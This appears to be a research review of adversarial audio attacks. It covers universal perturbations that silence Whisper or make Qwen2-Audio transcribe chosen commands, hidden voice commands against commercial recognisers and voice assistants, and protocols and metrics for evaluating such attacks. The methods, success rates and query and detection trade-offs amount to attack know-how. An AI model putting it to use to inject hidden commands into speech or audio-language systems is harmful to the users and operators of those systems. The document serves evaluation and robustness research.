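A few thousand recordings have been enough to silence Whisper. *Muting Whisper* used 2,864 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, or 5.3 hours of speech, to build a separate clip for each of eight versions of the model. Every clip silenced its version on at least 97.8% of unseen audiobook recordings. The lowest rate on talks, television and volunteers' recordings was 92.4%. Ma and colleagues used the same part of LibriSpeech to build a longer clip for Qwen2-Audio. That clip silenced the model on 99.9% of unseen audiobook recordings and at least 96.7% of recordings in three other English collections.

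Neither team varied the size of the set, so a few hundred recordings might have worked just as well. But with success rates this close to 100%, more speech of the same kind could add very little.

Ziv and colleagues used about ten times as many recordings for a harder goal, making Qwen2-Audio transcribe a chosen command. They built one perturbation per command from about 28,500 audiobook recordings. The perturbation for "Unlock the door" worked on 94.5% of unseen audiobook recordings, 97.7% of banking calls and 85.5% of one-word clips. The one for "Hey Qwen" worked on only 61.0% of the one-word clips, even though the researchers counted alternative spellings of the name as successes. They suspect that one-second clips leave too little time for the attack, in which case more training speech would not help.

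It is unclear how long they optimised the attack. They report 30,000 iterations with an effective batch of 64, which would mean 1.92 million recordings, or about 67 passes through the data. But they also report 8.2 iterations per second with the same batch settings. That would be 525 recordings per second, each run forwards and backwards through Whisper's largest encoder, which seems too fast for the single graphics card they name. If each iteration covered one recording, they made only about one pass. Evaluators can prevent this confusion by separately reporting the number of updates and the number of recordings processed.

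Lu and colleagues' attack needed far more processing. They used batches of 1,024 recordings and kept the learning rate constant for the first 50,000 iterations. Those iterations alone made 182 passes through the 281,241 recordings. The attack still failed on long target sentences, so a large dataset and many passes can't make up for a target that is too difficult.

Studies of image attacks show more clearly how success changes with the size of a small dataset. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) tests sets of 32 to 256 images with 1,000 iterations. The perturbation built from 32 images fooled the classifier on more than half of 10,000 unseen images. Larger sets did better without more iterations, whereas *SoundBreak* might lead a reader to expect the opposite.

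*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) covers a wider range of training set sizes, using a network that generates perturbations for small images. The network fooled the classifier 17.1% of the time when trained on 50 images and 80.2% when trained on 10,000. Going from 40,000 to 50,000 made almost no difference. The success rate for speech may well also rise steeply and then level off, but it could level off at a very different point, since recordings vary in length and a transcript has far more possible values than an image label.

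### Variety as well as quantity

More recordings of the same kind may not help if the attack has to work on something different. Hussain and colleagues built perturbations from two sets of videos, one of general scenes and one of musical performances. The table shows the results when the objective was to change the encoder's output.

| Built from | Success on general scenes | Success on musical performances |
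|---|---|---|
| General scenes | 89.1% | 12.9% |
| Musical performances | 2.3% | 89.1% |

An attack built for either set of questions succeeds on 89% of that set, so the failures must come from the mismatch between the two. Music sounds different from everyday scenes, but the music questions also ask for short answers instead of a choice from a list, so the sound may not be the only cause. The researchers didn't build a perturbation from both sets together, which would have shown whether a mixture solves the problem and how much it lowers the success rate on each set.

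Attacks on speech models have transferred better to new kinds of recording than to new languages and tasks. Ma and colleagues' clip, built from English, silenced 98.4% of Chinese recordings but only 74.0% of German ones. The German rate fell to 58.7% when the model translated the speech into French instead of transcribing it. The clip in *Muting Whisper* for the medium-sized multilingual model silenced 97.8% of English audiobook recordings but only 10.5% of French recordings that the model was translating into English. An attacker who wants one clip for several tasks would probably do better to include those tasks in the optimisation than to add more English transcription.

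Variety in length may matter too. The recordings that the medium-sized model still transcribed despite the attack averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for those it didn't. A construction set with more long recordings might have made the attack fail less often.

Researchers can also create variety without collecting more speech. Coda and colleagues built a sound to play on a loop while people speak one-word commands, so the attacker can't control which part of the loop coincides with the word. When they shifted the sound by a random amount at each step of the optimisation, it succeeded on 30% to 37% of clips at every alignment. A sound built from the same recordings without the shifts succeeded on 35% at the alignment used in training and on fewer than 15% at any other.

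The construction set can also determine whose speech an attack affects. Ma and colleagues used English and French recordings to build a clip meant to silence only English. It silenced 85.4% of the English recordings and none of the French ones. An attacker couldn't learn from English speech alone how to leave French unaffected.

### Separating data, iterations and passes

Measuring a perturbation's success rate on both the recordings used to build it and unseen speech usually shows what to change first. If the rate is low on both, more recordings are unlikely to help, and the attacker needs a longer search, a looser limit on the perturbation or an easier target. If the rate is high on the construction set but low on unseen recordings from the same collection, the construction set is too small. If the rate drops only on recordings from other collections, the construction set is too uniform.

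A larger set of recordings takes no extra computing if the number of iterations and the batch size are fixed, because each iteration processes the same number of recordings. An attacker with free access to LibriSpeech therefore has little reason to use only 1,000 recordings, unless the larger set slows the optimisation. Set size matters more when suitable speech is scarce, for example when the attack has to work on calls to one company.

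An experiment can separate the effects by crossing several set sizes with several numbers of iterations. With one recording per iteration, the number of passes is the number of iterations divided by the set size, so the three can't all be varied independently. If the set size and the number of iterations both increase by a factor of four at each step, the same number of passes appears in several cells. Each cell in this design shows the number of passes.

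| Construction set | 32,000 iterations | 128,000 iterations | 512,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recordings | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| 4,000 recordings | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| 16,000 recordings | 2 | 8 | 32 |

Each row shows the effect of longer optimisation on the same data, and each column shows the effect of more data with the same amount of computation. Data and iterations increase together across the three cells with 32 passes. The success rate would be the same down each column if it depended only on iterations, and the same in those three cells if it depended only on passes.

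The evaluator should repeat the grid with at least five random seeds, drawing new recordings each time, with the smaller sets as subsets of the larger ones. The learning rate should follow the same iteration schedule at every set size, and no run should stop early. If the learning rate is constant, the evaluator can save checkpoints of each long run at 32,000 and 128,000 iterations instead of doing separate shorter runs, so five repetitions take 15 runs and 7.68 million iterations. At the speed Ziv and colleagues report, that would take about 260 hours on one graphics card.

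All the runs need the same distortion limit, strict enough that speech remains easy to understand, and the evaluator should record the loudness of each finished perturbation. A few extra runs with different batch sizes would show whether the number of updates or the number of recordings processed matters more. For example, 32,000 iterations with batches of 16 process as many recordings as 512,000 iterations with batches of one.

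Measuring the effect of variety requires a separate comparison in which the number of recordings stays fixed. The evaluator could build one perturbation from 4,000 audiobook recordings and another from 1,000 recordings each of audiobooks, talks, phone calls and voice commands, using the same number of iterations for both. Testing both perturbations on unseen recordings of all four kinds, and of a fifth kind that neither set includes, would show whether the mixed set helps with new kinds of speech or only with the kinds it contains.

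## Testing attacks on commercial services and through the air

An evaluator with a recogniser on their own computer can run the same test twice and get the same result. A commercial transcription service may give different results, because the company can replace the model without telling its customers. The company also charges for queries and may notice an account that sends thousands of similar recordings. Playing an attack through the air adds more variation, since the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound.

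### Four published success rates

Researchers have measured success and cost differently for four attacks under these conditions. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used a service's transcripts to train a local imitation of its recogniser, then combined this substitute with a stronger open model to hide commands in songs. *KENKU* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) needed no substitute, and altered a song until its acoustic features resembled those of the spoken command. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with a synthetic voice speaking the command and distorted it to make it hard for people to understand. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented ZQ-Attack, which optimises a song against four open recognisers in the hope that it will also fool a commercial one.

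| Attack | Published success rate | Successful commands | Commands | Carrier recordings | Queries | Local computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | 98% on devices | 49 of 50 | 10 per device | 5 songs | about 1,500 per service for training, plus checks | one substitute recogniser per service |
| KENKU | 100% on five services | 50 of 50 | 10 | 5 songs | for tuning and final tests | about 30 seconds per file |
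| ALIF | 95.8% on four services | 46 of 48 | 12 | none | about 35 per file | up to 50 updates per file |
| ZQ-Attack | 100% on four services | 40 of 40 | 10 | 5 songs | none while building the files | about 10 minutes per run |

All four studies count a command as a success if at least one file carrying it works. The totals combine results for the same few commands on several targets, so 40 successes out of 40 are much weaker evidence than successes with 40 different commands would be.

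The 98% for Devil's Whisper comes from playing files to voice assistants, except in IBM's case. IBM had no such device, so Chen and colleagues sent a recording of the playback to its transcription service. When they sent the files directly to transcription services, they succeeded with 44 of 50 commands, including only 4 of 10 on Amazon's. The 95.8% for ALIF is from the best of seven settings, which averaged about 91%.

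Wu and colleagues tuned KENKU on ten commands, so their test on 60 commands with fixed settings is better evidence. In that test, the average success rate for commands hidden in songs was 98.7%, close to the original 100%. Cheng and colleagues added 20 commands after reviewers said such an efficient attack deserved a larger test, and succeeded in 79 of 80 combinations of command and service. Fang and colleagues also tried 20 more commands, in a single song, and all worked on all four services.

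These rates don't measure whether a listener would notice the command. Several reviewers found ALIF's recordings easy to understand. In ALIF's listening test, the five native English speakers had a word error rate of 55%, so they probably recovered nearly half the words.

### Counting queries and fees

Cheng and colleagues report that ALIF is 97.7% more query-efficient than Devil's Whisper because it needs 35 queries instead of 1,500. But the 35 queries produce one file, while the 1,500 were used to train a substitute model for ten commands, or 150 per command. Cheng and colleagues made ten files for each command and chose the best, which took about 350 queries. Devil's Whisper used further queries to generate its files, so its total may have been higher than ALIF's, but a 97.7% saving is far from certain.

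The attacks also start from different audio. ALIF starts with speech that the recogniser can already transcribe as the command, and uses its queries to test how far it can distort that speech. An attack that hides a command in a song has to make the recogniser transcribe words that are not in the song.

ALIF also has a version that checks each file only once, after the last update. It succeeded with about a third of the commands, but Cheng and colleagues again made ten files per command, so finding a working one could take up to ten queries. If the files had succeeded independently and with equal probability, about 4% of them would have worked.

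Time figures can also be misleading when other researchers copy them. The 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues lists 4.6 hours for Devil's Whisper, but this is the length of the speech used to train the substitute model, not the time needed to make an attack. To get that speech, Chen and colleagues sent the service about 1,500 clips of roughly 25 seconds each, about 10.4 hours in total, and kept those it transcribed correctly and with high confidence. A company that charged by the minute would have billed them for more than twice the 4.6 hours. The figure also leaves out the time spent generating attack files, which was about an hour per file when Wu and colleagues reran the attack.

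Surveys of the same attacks report different query counts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* lists about 100 queries for *CommanderSong* and 300,000 for SGEA, while Fang and colleagues list about 1,000 and 100,000. *CommanderSong* describes a white-box attack, so its "queries" are probably iterations. For Occam, an attack that uses only the final transcript, Fang and colleagues give about 10,000 queries in their overview and 30,000 in their results.

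Cheng and colleagues cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's transcription service, or 0.4 cents each. At that price, 350 queries cost $1.40, 1,500 cost $6 and 30,000 cost $120. The fee for one command is therefore modest even for an inefficient attack, and the attacker may care more about the risk of being noticed. Fees matter more to an evaluator, because testing a 30,000-query attack once on each of 100 recordings would cost about $12,000.

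### Costs that remain with zero queries

ZQ-Attack builds a file without querying the target, but Fang and colleagues report that each run takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, hiding ten commands in each of five songs would take 50 runs, or a little over eight hours. Fang and colleagues also had to obtain four open recognisers and run them locally. In a test with one song, the average success rate rose from 81.25% with one of these recognisers to 98.75% with two and 100% with all four, so part of the attack's success depends on running more than one.

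Choosing a file that works can also take queries to the target. Each run saves a candidate after every step at which all four open recognisers transcribe the audio as the command, so one run can produce many. Fang and colleagues count the command as a success if any candidate works on the target. An attacker who cannot test the candidates has to pick one without knowing whether it works.

The reported signal-to-noise ratios suggest that the choice of candidates depended on the service. When Fang and colleagues hid "ask me a question" in one song, the ratio was 23.5 decibels for Microsoft's service and 28.7 for OpenAI's. The method builds its candidates without using either service, so the two figures must refer to different candidates or to averages over different groups of them. The researchers could identify the successful candidates only by sending them to the services.

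The paper doesn't report what share of candidates worked on the four services, but an average of 65% worked across 16 open recognisers that weren't used to build the attack. On one of these, the medium-sized version of Citrinet, all ten commands counted as successes although only 16% of candidates worked. For "send a text", the share was 2.6%, so an attacker picking candidates at random would need about 39 tries on average.

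KENKU also relies on queries that are easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues optimise each file without querying the service, but they tune one setting for each service by trying different values and checking which files work. A binary search over whole numbers from 10 to 100 takes about seven steps, so testing one file for each of ten commands at every step would take about 70 queries. That is very few, but an attacker without access to the service could not make them.

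### Commands, files and playbacks

The success rate per command is the share of commands for which at least one attempt works. The rate per file is the share of files that work, and the rate per playback is the share of playbacks that work. These rates can differ widely. When Fang and colleagues played ZQ-Attack's files to Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, they made ten files per command and played each up to three times. Every command succeeded, but an average of only 6.6 of the ten files per command worked.

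Chen and colleagues report playback results in unusual detail. In July 2019, they tested one file for each of eight commands and played each file ten times. Every file worked at least three times, so the success rate per command was 100%, but only 46 of the 80 playbacks (57.5%) worked. In their main test, they counted a file as a success if it worked at least twice in 30 playbacks, but for 38 of the 50 commands, more than a third of the playbacks worked.

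The next table shows how much such rules can affect the result for a hypothetical attack in which each playback of each file has an independent 10% chance of success.

| Rule for counting a command as a success | Similar to | Success rate per command |
|---|---|---|
| One file works on its only playback | | 10% |
| One file works at least once in ten playbacks | ALIF on voice assistants | 65% |
| Any of five files works within three playbacks | KENKU, if all five songs are tried | 79% |
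| One file works at least twice in 30 playbacks | Devil's Whisper | 82% |
| Any of ten files works within three playbacks | ZQ-Attack | 96% |

In practice, a file that fails once often fails again, so playbacks are not independent and the differences between the rules would usually be smaller. But a reader who saw only 65% and 96% might conclude that the second attack was much better, even though the attacks are identical.

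The equipment also differs between studies. Wu and colleagues played KENKU's files on a laptop ten centimetres from a phone, and 38% of their 60 commands worked on Alexa. When Fang and colleagues reran KENKU with a separate loudspeaker and an Amazon Echo Dot, 9 of 10 commands worked. Differences in the commands and the number of files may explain some of this gap, but the loudspeaker and the microphone probably matter too. Distance certainly matters, because when Wu and colleagues tested the same 60 commands on three voice assistants, the average success rate fell from 56% at ten centimetres to 13% at one metre.

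Tests also differ in what the device has to recognise. Chen and colleagues included a wake-up phrase, such as "Hey Cortana", in the commands for most devices. Wu and colleagues pressed a button to make the assistant listen, so their attack did not need a wake-up phrase.

### Ten playbacks of one file

Protopopov's over-the-air experiments on wav2vec 2.0, published in March 2026, show why the number of playbacks is a poor measure of the size of a test. He built eight attack files and played each ten times, so the 80 playbacks tested only eight attacks. He optimised most of the files using simulations of the speaker and microphone response, more than 700 rooms, and small timing shifts. For half the files, he also tried to keep the perturbation below the estimated hearing threshold.

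| Simulation | No weight on hearing threshold | Generation time | Some weight on hearing threshold | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three effects | 0 of 10 | 1.0 hour | 4 of 10 | 11.5 hours |
| No speaker or microphone response | 0 of 10 | 1.4 hours | 2 of 10 | 8.2 hours |
| No rooms | 0 of 10 | 0.3 hours | 0 of 10 | 1.1 hours |
| No time shifts | 0 of 10 | 0.5 hours | 1 of 10 | 5.0 hours |

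Across all eight files, 7 of 80 playbacks worked. Three files worked at least once, and the best worked in four of its ten playbacks. The test included only one file for each combination of settings, so these figures don't show how often the full method would produce a working file.

Protopopov concludes that the hearing constraint unexpectedly made the attack more effective. Three of the four comparisons support this, but the constrained files were also optimised for much longer. The search raised the weight only after a file had worked in every simulated room, then continued optimising. Running the unconstrained search for the same 11.5 hours would help separate the effects of the constraint and the extra time. Testing several files for each setting would show whether the difference is reliable.

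Ten files with the most successful settings would take about 115 hours to generate, so it is easy to see why a researcher would play one file ten times instead. Repeated playbacks are worthwhile when files are expensive, provided there are several files. If a file costs $c_f$ to make, a playback costs $c_p$, and the results of two playbacks of the same file have a correlation of $\rho$, the most efficient number of playbacks per file is about

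$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_p}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If a playback takes one minute and the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives about 26 playbacks per file when each file takes 11.5 hours to make. When a file takes 30 seconds to make, as with KENKU, the formula gives less than one, so the evaluator should play each file once and make as many files as possible.

### Services that change

Attacks on commercial services can stop working for reasons unrelated to their design. Chen and colleagues fooled Siri with seven files in January 2019, but the files no longer worked from July 2019. KENKU succeeded with all ten commands on Alibaba's service when Wu and colleagues tested it, but with none when Fang and colleagues reran the attack. Fang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser. The setting that Wu and colleagues tuned for each service could also have been wrong for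 the rerun. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a dated set of reference recordings.

To measure the effect of time, Cheng and colleagues collected 50 to 100 working adversarial files for each of four services on 1 October 2022, then sent them to the services again three months later.

| Service | Files still working on 1 January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% |
| Tencent | 94.1% |
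| Microsoft | 91.5% |
| iFlytek | 74.0% |

The percentages were the same in three further tests over the next 15 days. They cover only files that had already succeeded, so they can't be compared with the success rate of a new attack. Most of ALIF's files still worked after those three months, but Cheng and colleagues didn't resend files from other attacks on the same dates, so the results don't show whether ALIF's files survive updates better than others do.

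As with a new defence, an evaluator who returns to an updated service should test both the old files and newly built ones.

Even on a single day, an attack's success can vary between one company's models and services, so naming only "Google" or "Microsoft" doesn't identify the target precisely. Google offered four recognition models when Chen and colleagues ran their tests. Files from a simpler version of their attack succeeded with all ten commands on the model for phone calls and with none on the model for commands and searches. Cheng and colleagues found that, of ten files that worked on Microsoft's transcription service, five also worked on its subtitling tool.

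The most recent of the four papers is from 2024, so their percentages are not estimates for services in late 2026. The 2026 tests of T-SemAttack included a recogniser from iFlytek, which KENKU and ALIF also targeted. But T-SemAttack is untargeted, so its word error rates don't show whether an attacker could still make that recogniser output a chosen command.

### A protocol for services and devices

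Before testing, evaluators should choose the commands, set the number of files per command and the number of playbacks, and define what counts as success. Each test record should include the date and time, the name of the service, the model and language options, and the version number if the company provides one. For a device, the record should also include its software version, the loudspeaker, the volume, the distance, the room and the background noise. Evaluators should use their own accounts and devices and follow the provider's rules for security testing.

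The evaluator should interleave the methods. For each command, they can send one file from every method and one of each control in random order. If the company updates the model halfway through, the update then affects every method to a similar extent. For playback, the evaluator should spread the tests over several sessions and set up the equipment again each time, because ten playbacks in a row share the same position and background noise.

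| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The command in plain speech | whether the service and equipment recognise the command at all |
| The carrier recording without an attack | whether the recording triggers the command by itself |
| The carrier mixed with plain speech, at the attack's signal-to-noise ratio | whether the attack does better than simple mixing |
| A fixed set of older clean and attacked files | whether the service has changed |

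Chen and colleagues used the first and third controls. Plain speech worked in all 80 playbacks, so a faulty speaker did not cause their attack's failures. When they mixed plain speech into the songs at about the attack's signal-to-noise ratio, seven of the eight commands never worked. The eighth, "take a picture", worked in nine of ten playbacks, compared with five for the attack. The first control would also have helped explain the poor results on Amazon's transcription service, which failed to recognise some of the commands even in plain speech.

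The evaluator should send the fixed set at the start, middle and end of the test and compare the transcripts word for word. If several clean transcripts change, the service has probably changed too, and the evaluator should report the results from before and after the change separately. If the transcripts stay the same, a large update is less likely, but a small one could still have gone unnoticed.

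The query log should separately count the queries used for tuning, failed searches, file selection and the final test. It should also record refused and unanswered queries, the seconds of audio sent, and the fee charged. A refused query gives the operator a chance to notice the attack, even if it is free. If the operator blocks the account, the evaluation should report the number of queries made before the block and count the remaining attempts as failures under that account's budget.

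The evaluator can report the success rate per command, per file and per playback, each with its own denominator. When calculating confidence intervals, the evaluator should group files for the same command and playbacks of the same file. Reported fees and computing time should cover every file the evaluator made, including those that never worked.

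## Comparing attacks that differ in success and cost

One attack on a speech recogniser may succeed more often than another but take a hundred times as long. Researchers disagree about how much the extra time should count. In an invented example, three attacks are designed to make the same recogniser transcribe audio as a chosen sentence. They use the same 100 recordings, success rule, distortion limit and graphics card, so their success rates are comparable.

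| Attack | Method | Success rate | Time per recording | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long search for each recording | 98% | 3,600 seconds | none |
| B | short search for each recording | 80% | 40 seconds | none |
| C | trained generator | 60% | 0.01 seconds | 20 GPU-hours |

Attack A always completes its full search of 10,000 passes through the recogniser. Attack B stops at its first success. It takes 20 seconds when it succeeds and 120 seconds when it fails, and it averages 40 seconds and about 110 passes. Once trained, attack C doesn't use the recogniser at all.

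### When cost should count

Researchers who test defences mostly want the strongest attack and treat its cost as secondary. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence works only if no attack allowed by its stated assumptions can get past it. They advise evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as the best attack requires. Strong attacks also reveal rare failures that can occur without an attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

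*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) rejects artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack, it argues, is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. The paper's results support this view, since its attacks defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference. The designers of one defence, which randomly resized and padded images, had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, but the new attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

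Other researchers judge practical threats by first considering the attacker's resources. Abdullah and colleagues complain that query counts and times are often missing, so readers can't see what advantage a new attack has over older ones. Wen and colleagues also say a workable attack must be efficient, although their summary table of attacks has no column for time or queries.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) treats attack and defence as a game in which the attacker incurs initial and ongoing costs. Some of the initial costs, such as time spent gathering information, may arise even if the attacker never attacks. A failed attack can also harm the attacker by showing the defender how to detect the next one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) calls an attack impractical when the information it requires would cost the attacker too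 much. It suggests that the difficulty of white-box attacks likely explains why people have seen so few adversarial attacks outside research. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who picks changes at random, in response to the argument that real attackers may not compute gradients at all.

The two sides disagree most directly about defences that slow an attack. Abdullah and colleagues call a defence strong if it significantly raises the resources an attack requires, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives no credit for a tenfold delay. Abdullah and colleagues also reviewed five defences for speech systems and found no figures for how much any of them raised the resources an attacker needs.

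The right view depends on what the defence's designers claim. If they claim that no perturbation within the distortion limit can succeed, one successful attack disproves the claim, even if the search took a month. If they claim that attacks succeed on at most 10% of recordings, the evaluator has to measure the success rate, but the time each attack takes still doesn't matter. If they claim only that attacks become ten times as slow, the evaluator has to measure that time.

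An operator should be cautious about relying on that last kind of claim, because better algorithms can quickly reduce the computation an attack needs. Liu, Wan and colleagues published a much faster version of Carlini and Wagner's attack a year after the original. A limit on queries may protect a system for longer, because the operator controls it and a faster computer doesn't help the attacker evade it.

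### Rules for comparing attacks

Attacks can be compared by their success rates when each is given the same amount of time. With one minute per recording, B succeeds on 80% of recordings, C on 60% and A on none, because A hasn't finished. With an hour, A has the highest success rate, at 98%. But B stops after two minutes, so a fair test would allow it 30 runs from different starting points in that hour.

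Attacks that need preparation are harder to compare on an equal budget. The next table shows how many successes to expect from each attack with the same total computing time and unlimited recordings.

| Total budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GPU-hours | 20 | 1,440 | 0 |
| 21 GPU-hours | 21 | 1,512 | 216,000 |

Attack C needs 20 hours of training before it can attack any recordings, but it can then attack 360,000 in the next hour. Comparing attacks at a single time budget can therefore make C look useless or better than the other attacks, depending on the budget chosen.

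Two attacks given the same number of tries may still use different amounts of computation. For the jailbreaking comparison in which one method had 392 tries and the other had one, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the second method 392 tries, using the prompts it produced during its search. That would make the success rates easier to compare, but the search itself took 500 optimisation steps.

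**Time to equal success.** An evaluator could instead compare how long each attack takes to reach a success rate of 80%. B reaches it in its normal running time, and C never does. A passes 80% at some point during its hour, but its final result doesn't show when, so using the full hour would overstate the time it needs. This comparison therefore requires measuring success rate over time. The chosen rate also determines which attacks can be compared, since all three can reach 60% but only A can reach 90%.

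Cost per success, the total cost divided by the number of successes, can be calculated for every attack, but attack C's value depends heavily on the number of recordings.

| Attack | Total for 100 recordings | Cost per success | Total for 10,000 recordings | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 GPU-hours | 3,673 seconds | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3,673 seconds |
| B | 1.1 GPU-hours | 50 seconds | 111 GPU-hours | 50 seconds |
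| C | 20 GPU-hours | 1,200 seconds | 20 GPU-hours | 12 seconds |

C has a lower total cost than B above about 1,800 recordings. Because C fails more often, its cost per success is lower than B's only above about 2,400 recordings.

GPU time per success can favour attacks that rarely work. An attack that took 0.1 seconds per recording and succeeded on 1% of recordings would take 10 seconds per success, less than B. The average can also hide how much time the last few successes take. Using A instead of B on all 100 recordings gives 18 more successes but takes about 99 more GPU-hours, or 5.5 GPU-hours for each extra success. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found similar diminishing returns when its attack tested more candidates at each step.

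An evaluator can average the success rate over a range of budgets by dividing the area under the success curve by the width of the range. In the next table, all of B's successes occur at 20 seconds and all of A's at 3,600 seconds. The calculation excludes C's preparation.

| Range of time per recording | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 hours, ordinary scale | 49% | 80% | 60% |
| 0 to 10 hours, ordinary scale | 88% | 80% | 60% |
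| 0.01 seconds to 2 hours, logarithmic scale | 5% | 35% | 60% |

A different attack ranks first in each row. The area is useful only if the evaluator has a reason for the range and scale, and sets both before seeing the results.

An attack is on the **Pareto front** if no other attack is at least as good on both success and cost and better on at least one. For 100 recordings, A and B are on the front, but C is not, because B succeeds more often and costs less. For 10,000 recordings, all three are on the front. The evaluator can find the front without deciding how much a success is worth, but the front doesn't show which of its attacks is best. It can also include an attack whose advantage is too small to matter or is due to chance, so the evaluator should show the uncertainty around each point.

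A single weighted score, which puts a price on each success and on computing time, produces one winner. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and an attacker has 10,000 recordings. C gives the highest profit if each success is worth less than about 9 cents, B if it is worth between 9 cents and $11, and A if it is worth more. An attacker may know the value of a success, but a researcher writing a general comparison usually doesn't. The researcher's choice of weights would then decide the winner, so it is better to report the values at which the ranking changes.

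### How AttackBench measures attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) provides a more standardised comparison for attacks on images. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. The researchers ran all 102 on five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 35 of them on four classifiers for the larger photographs in ImageNet. That makes 650 pairings of an implementation with a classifier, although the paper gives a total of 815.

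They put each classifier inside a wrapper, a layer of code that handles everything passing between the attack and the classifier. The wrapper counts the forward and backward passes for each image and allows 2,000 in total, enough for 1,000 ordinary iterations. After that, it returns the correct label on every forward pass and zero gradients on every backward pass, so the attack's code can keep running without an error but gets no more useful information.

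The wrapper also saves the successful image with the smallest distortion, because some attack programs return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better. The benchmark identifies each image by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that other researchers can check that they are using the same images.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, while others need a distortion limit set in advance. To compare them, Cinà and colleagues ran the second kind at ten limits. They doubled or halved the limit until they had found both a limit where the attack succeeded and a lower one where it failed, then narrowed the gap between the two. The ten runs shared the 2,000 passes, so each had about 100 iterations.

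The main score, optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best results that any of the tested attacks achieved. For each image, the benchmark finds the smallest distortion with which any attack succeeded. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images that the classifier still gets right when attack $a$ can use distortion up to $\varepsilon$, and let $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$ be the same share for the best results combined. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on clean images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest distortion at which $\rho_*$ reaches zero, the local optimality is

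$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image and zero if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. Global optimality is the average of this score over all the classifiers.

Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the smallest known distortions that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack needs distortions of 1, 3, 3 and 6 on the same images. Here $\varepsilon_0$ is 4 and $\rho$ is 1, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 4. The area for the best results is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 2.5. The range stops at 4, so the attack's 6 counts as 4, and its area is the average of 1, 3, 3 and 4, or 2.75. The score is $(4-2.75)/(4-2.5)$, or 83%.

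If the last image were much harder, with a best distortion of 40 and a distortion of 60 for this attack, the score would rise to 99%, even though the attack would have done no better on the other three images. One very resistant image can therefore hide most of the difference between two attacks.

Optimality accounts for computation only through the limit on passes. Two attacks that find the same perturbations get the same score, even if one uses 400 passes and the other uses 2,000. Cinà and colleagues report passes and running times separately, and which attack is more efficient can depend on the measure used. On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD both scored 92.9% when the benchmark measured distortion by total energy. APGD used fewer passes than DDN (1,530 versus 1,996), but the results table lists a longer running time for it (709 seconds versus 278).

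For attacks that change as few pixels as possible, this table gives the number of passes as an average over the five CIFAR-10 classifiers but gives the time for only the slowest classifier, so the times are also easy to misread. It lists 292 seconds for the attack σ-zero, but the average over all five classifiers was 130 seconds.

### Errors in attack code

AttackBench found that two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. With one distortion measure on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the ART library. By default, ART started the search from five random points instead of one, and the extra starts used up the limit of 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller distortions. With a larger limit, the same setting might have helped. The score therefore measures an implementation with its default settings and this limit rather than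 the best the algorithm can do.

APGD's original code scored 36.2% on ImageNet with another distortion measure, compared with 95.9% for the version in the AdvLib library. The two versions used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations of two attacks that made two backward passes where one would have been enough.

Three other programs crashed, one when any image still had the correct label after the first step, another on certain label numbers, and a third when it read past the end of a list. The introduction mentions five programming errors, but the main text describes only these three crashes and a missing feature. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, advises practitioners to check an implementation carefully before using it to judge a model.

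The benchmark has an online leaderboard, and researchers can add an attack without rerunning the old ones. If the new attack finds smaller perturbations, it improves the reference curve, and the scores of older attacks can fall. Anyone who quotes an optimality score should therefore give the date.

### What a speech version would need

A version of AttackBench for speech would need a different test of success. A classifier's forward pass gives its predicted label, so the wrapper can check immediately whether the attack has worked. An attack on an encoder-decoder recogniser usually feeds in the target sentence and computes its probability, which doesn't show what the recogniser would transcribe without being given that sentence. The wrapper would have to run the normal decoder from time to time and count that computation separately from the attack's own. When an attack reached its limit, the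 wrapper could return the clean transcript and zero gradients.

The benchmark would need a higher pass limit, or several limits. A 2,000-pass limit would stop A after a fifth of its search and would also cut short Carlini and Wagner's 5,000 iterations on DeepSpeech. The computation per pass also varies more for speech than for images of a fixed size, so the benchmark could also record the seconds of audio processed and the number of decoder steps.

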